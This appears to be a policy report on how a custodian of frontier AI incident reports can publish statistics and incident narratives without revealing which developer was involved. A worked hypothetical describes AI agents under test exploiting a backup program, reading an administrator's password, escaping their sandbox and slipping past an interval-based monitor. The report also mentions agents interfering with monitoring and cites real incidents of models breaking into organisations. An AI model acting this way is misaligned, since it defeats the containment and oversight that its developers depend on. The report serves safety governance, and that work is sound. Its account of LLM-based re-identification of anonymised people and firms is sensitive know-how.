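Because so few events count as critical safety incidents, the first published report may cover only one or two, or none. A total of one is hardly aggregated, and journalists would soon ask each developer whether it was responsible. The office also accepts reports from the public, so readers could not be sure that a developer had reported the incident, but they would still try to work out whose model was involved. A range such as "fewer than five" would better protect the developer's identity but give the public very little information.

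New York and Illinois have laws broadly similar to California's, and if they publish summaries too, readers could compare all three. A developer that discovered an incident on 20 December would have to tell New York within three days but could wait until 4 January to tell California. If New York then counted the incident in that year's figures and California counted it in the next year's, readers could guess that it happened around the new year. The states should agree on common periods and ranges before any of them publishes.

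It is also questionable whether these reports should be anonymous. CalMatters (2025) notes that California's report won't tell the public which models pose a threat. Anonymity makes sense for near misses, because developers report them voluntarily and might stop if named. But developers must report critical safety incidents, so anonymity does less to encourage candour about them. It also withholds more from the public, because most of these incidents involve actual harm.

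### A table the custodian could publish

Alder's custodian could publish this on 1 October, three months after the period ends.

| Reports from members, January to June | |
|---|---|
| Members | 6 |
| All near misses | 50–74 |
| Agent left its test environment | 25–49 |
| All other types | 25–49 |
| Agent runs | 2–5 million |
| Warnings sent to members | 4 |

The custodian uses the same ranges every half-year. It merges the password and monitoring cases so nobody can isolate the five that came only from Alder. It calculates the number of runs by secure computation. It doesn't publish a precise rate of near misses per run, because a reader who could estimate the number of runs might use the rate to work out the total number of near misses. The number of warnings needs no protection, since it describes what the custodian did.

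From this table, Birch can work out only that Alder reported at most 65 near misses, and at most 44 in which an agent left its test environment. The second limit is twice the true number. The ranges also hide information that readers would want. A rise from 51 near misses to 73 would not show up, while a rise from 74 to 75 would move the total into a higher range and look important.

Alder could solve much of this by letting the custodian publish the exact total. Statistical offices call such permission a waiver, and they then apply the p% rule to the largest firm that has not given one, which here is Birch, with 9 reports. Even with p at 30, the rule would require only 2.7 reports to remain after removing Alder's and Birch's. There are 11, so the custodian could safely replace "50–74" with 60.

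## How can the story of one incident be published without naming the firm?

To learn how near misses happen, other developers need an account of at least one. The custodian can disguise a total of 60 near misses by publishing a range instead, but a sequence of events is much harder to disguise, and the details that make an account useful are often the ones that suggest which firm it came from.

With so few companies, even weak clues can identify the firm. Suppose an account contains three unrelated details, each three times as likely to appear in a story about Alder as in one about any other developer. Together they multiply the odds that the story is about Alder by 27. A reader who began by thinking all six developers equally likely would now be 84 per cent sure it was Alder. If there were 1,000 developers, the same details would leave the reader less than 3 per cent sure.

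### Where the clues come from

A report that leaves out the firm's name can still identify it, because other people often hold part of the record. Hugging Face could not name its attacker in July, but it had its own logs and later published the exact dates of the attack, 9 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). Anyone who knew which developer had been running a hacking exam that week could have made a good guess. Stolen passwords are an even better clue, and they led OpenAI to recognise the break-in as its own, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

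Engineers also move between developers, and one who left Alder last year might recognise its test environment from a single sentence.

An account can also identify the victim. Anthropic did not name the three organisations that its models broke into, though it did name its testing partner, Irregular, according to Axios. In the most serious case, SC Media reports, the real company had the same name as a fictional one in the exercise. Anyone who had seen the exercise could probably identify the victim.

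### One incident at three levels of detail

Suppose the full account of Alder's escape through the backup program reads as follows, with the identifying details in bold.

> On the night of **3 March**, **Alder** was giving a **chip-design test** to **600 copies** of **Kestrel**, an unreleased model it had **trained to work for days without help**. The copies found a flaw in **a backup program called Larder**, used it to read an administrator's password and left their sandbox. For **eleven minutes** they downloaded files from **a university in Denmark**, which **posted a notice about the traffic** the next day. Alder's monitor checks outgoing traffic **every fifteen minutes** and stopped them at its next check.

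| Detail | Who could connect it to Alder |
|---|---|
| Names of the developer and model | Almost anyone |
| Training and number of copies | Rivals that follow Alder's papers and job adverts |
| Chip-design test | The company that built the test, and its other customers |
| Backup program | Its maker, which knows who its customers are |
| Date, duration and university | The university, whose logs contain the agents' internet addresses |
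| The notice | Anyone with a search engine |
| Fifteen-minute checks | Engineers who have left Alder for a rival |

The lightest rewriting removes names and exact dates:

> Early this year, a developer was giving an engineering test to several hundred copies of an unreleased model it had trained to work for days without help. The copies used a flaw in a backup program to read an administrator's password, left their sandbox and downloaded files from a university for eleven minutes. A monitor that checks outgoing traffic every fifteen minutes then stopped them.

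Other developers can still follow the whole chain of causes, but they can no longer tell whether they use the same program. Alder is hardly better protected, because the university and the former engineer would both recognise the story, and other readers might identify the firm by searching for the university's notice.

A second version is more general:

> AI agents being tested used a flaw in a supporting program to read a password, and reached the internet. A monitor that checked traffic only at intervals stopped them some minutes later.

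The former engineer can no longer be sure. But readers lose the hint that training for persistence may have contributed, and the fact that backup software was the weak point.

A third version keeps only the advice:

> Supporting software can give agents a way out of a test environment. Developers should limit its access and monitor traffic continuously.

This version is safe for Alder but almost useless to anyone else, because a competent security team already knows what it says. It also leaves out that an escape happened, which is the fact most likely to persuade a manager to pay for better monitoring. The second version is probably the best to publish, if users of the backup program get a separate warning.

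### What language models can work out

Much redaction software does little more than the first rewriting, and recent experiments suggest that this is weak protection. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) built 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people, so they knew who each speaker was. They removed people's names, then asked language models to identify the speakers, mostly with up to ten web searches. The five best set-ups identified the speaker in 47 to 48 per cent of cases. Three models identified 15 to 28 per cent without searching, using only what they had learned in training.

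Wen and Li then tested several ways of disguising 143 interviews that at least one model had solved. After software masked names of people, places and the like, at least one model still solved 85 per cent of the interviews. Replacing true details with plausible false ones cut the average success rate from 75 to 34 per cent, though some models detected the contradictions but treated them as transcription errors. But a custodian could not use false details, because another developer might act on them.

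Careful rewriting protects identities better than redacting names. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tests both on 53 real interviews whose speakers had been identified in earlier attacks. Redacting names left 26 to 40 of them identifiable, depending on the attacking model. The paper's own method uses a model with web search to find details that could identify the speaker, rewrites only those passages, and checks several versions for leaks and lost content. It left zero to seven identifiable and kept 72 to 76 per cent of the information measured.

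Such attacks cost so little that a journalist could afford to try one on every incident report a custodian has ever published. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of the Hacker News forum, then correctly identified 226 of them and named the wrong person for 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 a profile.

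Researchers in finance have run similar tests on companies rather than people, using the calls in which executives discuss results with investors. In *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus*, Greve and Sablica (2025) removed company names, executives and web addresses from such calls. One model still named the company in 89 per cent of the passages tested, and another did so in 93 per cent. One call by the chipmaker AMD was recognisable because it mentioned an analysts' day in New York on 6 May. Swapping the names of products and other organisations between companies lowered the rates to 56 and 60 per cent.

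Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, found that a model could name the company in 67 per cent of calls after software had masked the names, but in only 9 per cent after repeated rewriting. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, without web search, so a current model would probably do better. Disguising the calls also made the model's scores worse at predicting cuts in companies' credit ratings. About 59 per cent of this loss arose because the model judged the same passage differently without its context, and the rest because it lost evidence or relied on different evidence. An engineer who reads about "a supporting program" in a disguised report could misjudge the danger in the same way.

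In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to identifying one firm among six developers. They gave models 400 disguised summaries of company news, each with four possible companies from the same sector and of similar size. Commercial models picked the right company 62 to 74 per cent of the time, and an open model did so 32 per cent of the time. A guess based only on how much news each company attracts was right 28 per cent of the time.

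The success rates in these experiments are a reason for caution, but they don't predict how often a model could identify the AI developer in an incident report, because none of the experiments used such reports. The models may have seen the financial calls and news in training, whereas nobody has published Alder's near miss. A model would have to connect the account to what is publicly known about Alder, which should be harder. But it would have only six names to choose from, and Alder's rivals know things that no model could look up.

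A custodian can measure the risk for itself before publishing. It could give several models the draft and the list of six developers, ask them to name the source, and make the account more general if they pick Alder more often than chance would explain. Two of Wen and Li's five best set-ups used open models, so the custodian could run models that are good at this task on its own machines. It would have to be careful with web searches, because they could reveal details of the incident to Google, which is also a frontier developer. A draft that passes may fail a year later, when models are better and more of Alder's history is public.

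### Ways to publish the lesson

**Delay** gives the maker of the backup program time to fix it, and fewer people will remember the night of the incident. It does little to stop a model with web search from identifying the firm, since the university's notice may be as easy to find in a year as it was in March. Some outsiders may also know about the incident before the report is published, such as customers whom the developer had to warn about exposed data.

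The custodian could merge Alder's escape with similar ones at Birch and Cedar, so that no company matches every detail. It would have to say that the account combines several cases, or readers would draw conclusions from a sequence of events that never happened. Merging can't hide the source of the five cases of interference with monitoring, because they all came from Alder.

A publisher can often keep more of the lesson by describing the control that failed instead of the event. For example, "A monitor that checks traffic at intervals can miss an escape shorter than the interval" applies to every developer and does not reveal that Alder's interval was fifteen minutes.

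It can be better still for the custodian to release a test, such as one that leaves a dummy password where a backup program can reach it and records whether agents take it. Developers would find out whether they have the same problem without learning which firm had the incident. The Linux Foundation says SAFE might publish tests, detection rules, machine-readable policies and reference configurations. Detection rules are likely to be less useful for agents than for ordinary malware. Jacob Krell, quoted by Muncaster, points out that agents' failures often have no fixed signature for a rule to match.

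Security teams also limit who sees a warning by labelling it under the Traffic Light Protocol, a convention maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. A warning labelled red is for the individual recipients only. Amber allows sharing with people who need to know in the recipient's organisation and its clients, and "amber+strict" only with those in the organisation. Green allows sharing within a wider community, and clear allows sharing with anyone.

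The labels control who may pass information on, but a recipient can still recognise its source. In a frontier AI scheme, the other members are the readers best able to recognise Alder, and they would normally receive the fuller version, so the custodian should give them less detail about the event than it gives the software's maker.

| Recipient | What it receives | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the backup program | The flaw and how to reproduce it, without Alder's name | Red |
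| The other five developers | A warning to disconnect the program; after the fix, the second version above and a test | Amber+strict |
| The public | The failed control and the test, after the fix | Clear |

Alder could also agree to let the custodian name it. The custodian could then publish a full account, leaving out only anything dangerous, which is the most useful outcome for readers. But if five of six developers routinely agree to be named, everyone will assume that an anonymous account came from the sixth.

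### Who approves the text

Alder should see the draft, because it knows the facts best and may spot a clue that the custodian missed. Accascina, writing in CircleID, argues that lessons should be public by default, with any exceptions "narrow, documented, reviewable and time-limited". He also warns against treating damage to a company's reputation as a danger to the public.

Alder might have ten working days to object on one of three grounds. If Alder points out a factual error, the custodian checks the evidence and corrects the draft. If Alder shows that a detail would identify it, the custodian must make that detail more general, because the custodian promised confidentiality. Alder could use this right to push the account towards the third version, but it could not stop the custodian from publishing the failed control and a test.

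If Alder claims that publication would be dangerous, a small panel should decide whether to publish. The panel might include an outside security specialist, a member of the custodian's staff and someone who represents the public, but nobody from Alder or a rival. It would record its reasons, and any decision to withhold material would lapse after 90 days unless the panel renewed it. The custodian could publish the number of accounts it is withholding, as a range if necessary, so that outsiders would notice if withholding became routine.

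### The argument for naming companies

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven design choices for a reporting scheme, including its policy goal and the anonymity of its reporters. The policy goal should largely determine whether reports are anonymous. A scheme needs names if it aims to hold companies to account, but it can often do without them if it aims to fix a shared weakness.

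Public pressure works only on a company that people can identify. Within three days of OpenAI's announcement in July, AI executives had demanded details and OpenAI had promised a technical report "for everyone" (Fortune, 2026). That report revealed the warnings that OpenAI had missed.

Naming the firm can also prompt its competitors to act. Anthropic started reviewing its old test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. A warning that didn't name OpenAI might have had the same effect, especially if it came with a test, but it would have been easier to ignore.

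Customers also have good reason to want the firm named. A hospital that runs a faulty model needs to know which model it is, and it can't learn that from a report about "a developer". The developer should warn its customers directly, whatever the custodian publishes. Customers might also want to compare companies' records, but publishing names would make the developer that reports the most incidents look the most dangerous.

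Anonymity can also be unfair to other developers, because readers will guess and some will guess wrong. Wen and Li found that when a model's search had turned up the right person but the model gave a different answer, it named a specific wrong person in 82 per cent of cases. A vague account of Alder's escape could similarly lead readers to blame Birch.

The main objection to naming companies is that they would share less. The Frontier Model Forum describes voluntary exchanges with government as "shaped by mutual agreement about what is useful to share", and a company that expected to be named would agree to less. Nobody seems to have measured how much less. The closest evidence comes from aviation, where the main industry groups agreed to recommend NASA's reporting system once its database no longer contained airlines' names.

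The reply is convincing for near misses. If Alder stayed silent about an escape that did no harm, nobody else could report it, and the public would learn neither what happened nor the firm's name. The reply is much weaker when outsiders have been harmed, because they may speak anyway and the law may already require a report.

### When anonymity is already lost

The custodian should stop disguising a developer once it has named itself or a victim or regulator has identified it with good evidence. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, names Anthropic in its title. An account of "a developer whose models entered three organisations" would not hide Anthropic's identity, and readers would lose the details removed to disguise it. The victims may still need protection, since Anthropic never named them.

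Even then, the custodian should take the name and the facts from public sources. Alder may have admitted to an escape without mentioning that it filed a report, or that an engineer had ignored a warning. The promise of confidentiality still covers both, so the custodian should ask Alder before publishing either.

If journalists ask about a rumour that Alder was responsible, the custodian should decline to comment, and it should do the same when they ask about developers that had nothing to do with the incident. If it denied false rumours about Birch and Cedar, its silence about Alder would effectively confirm that rumour.
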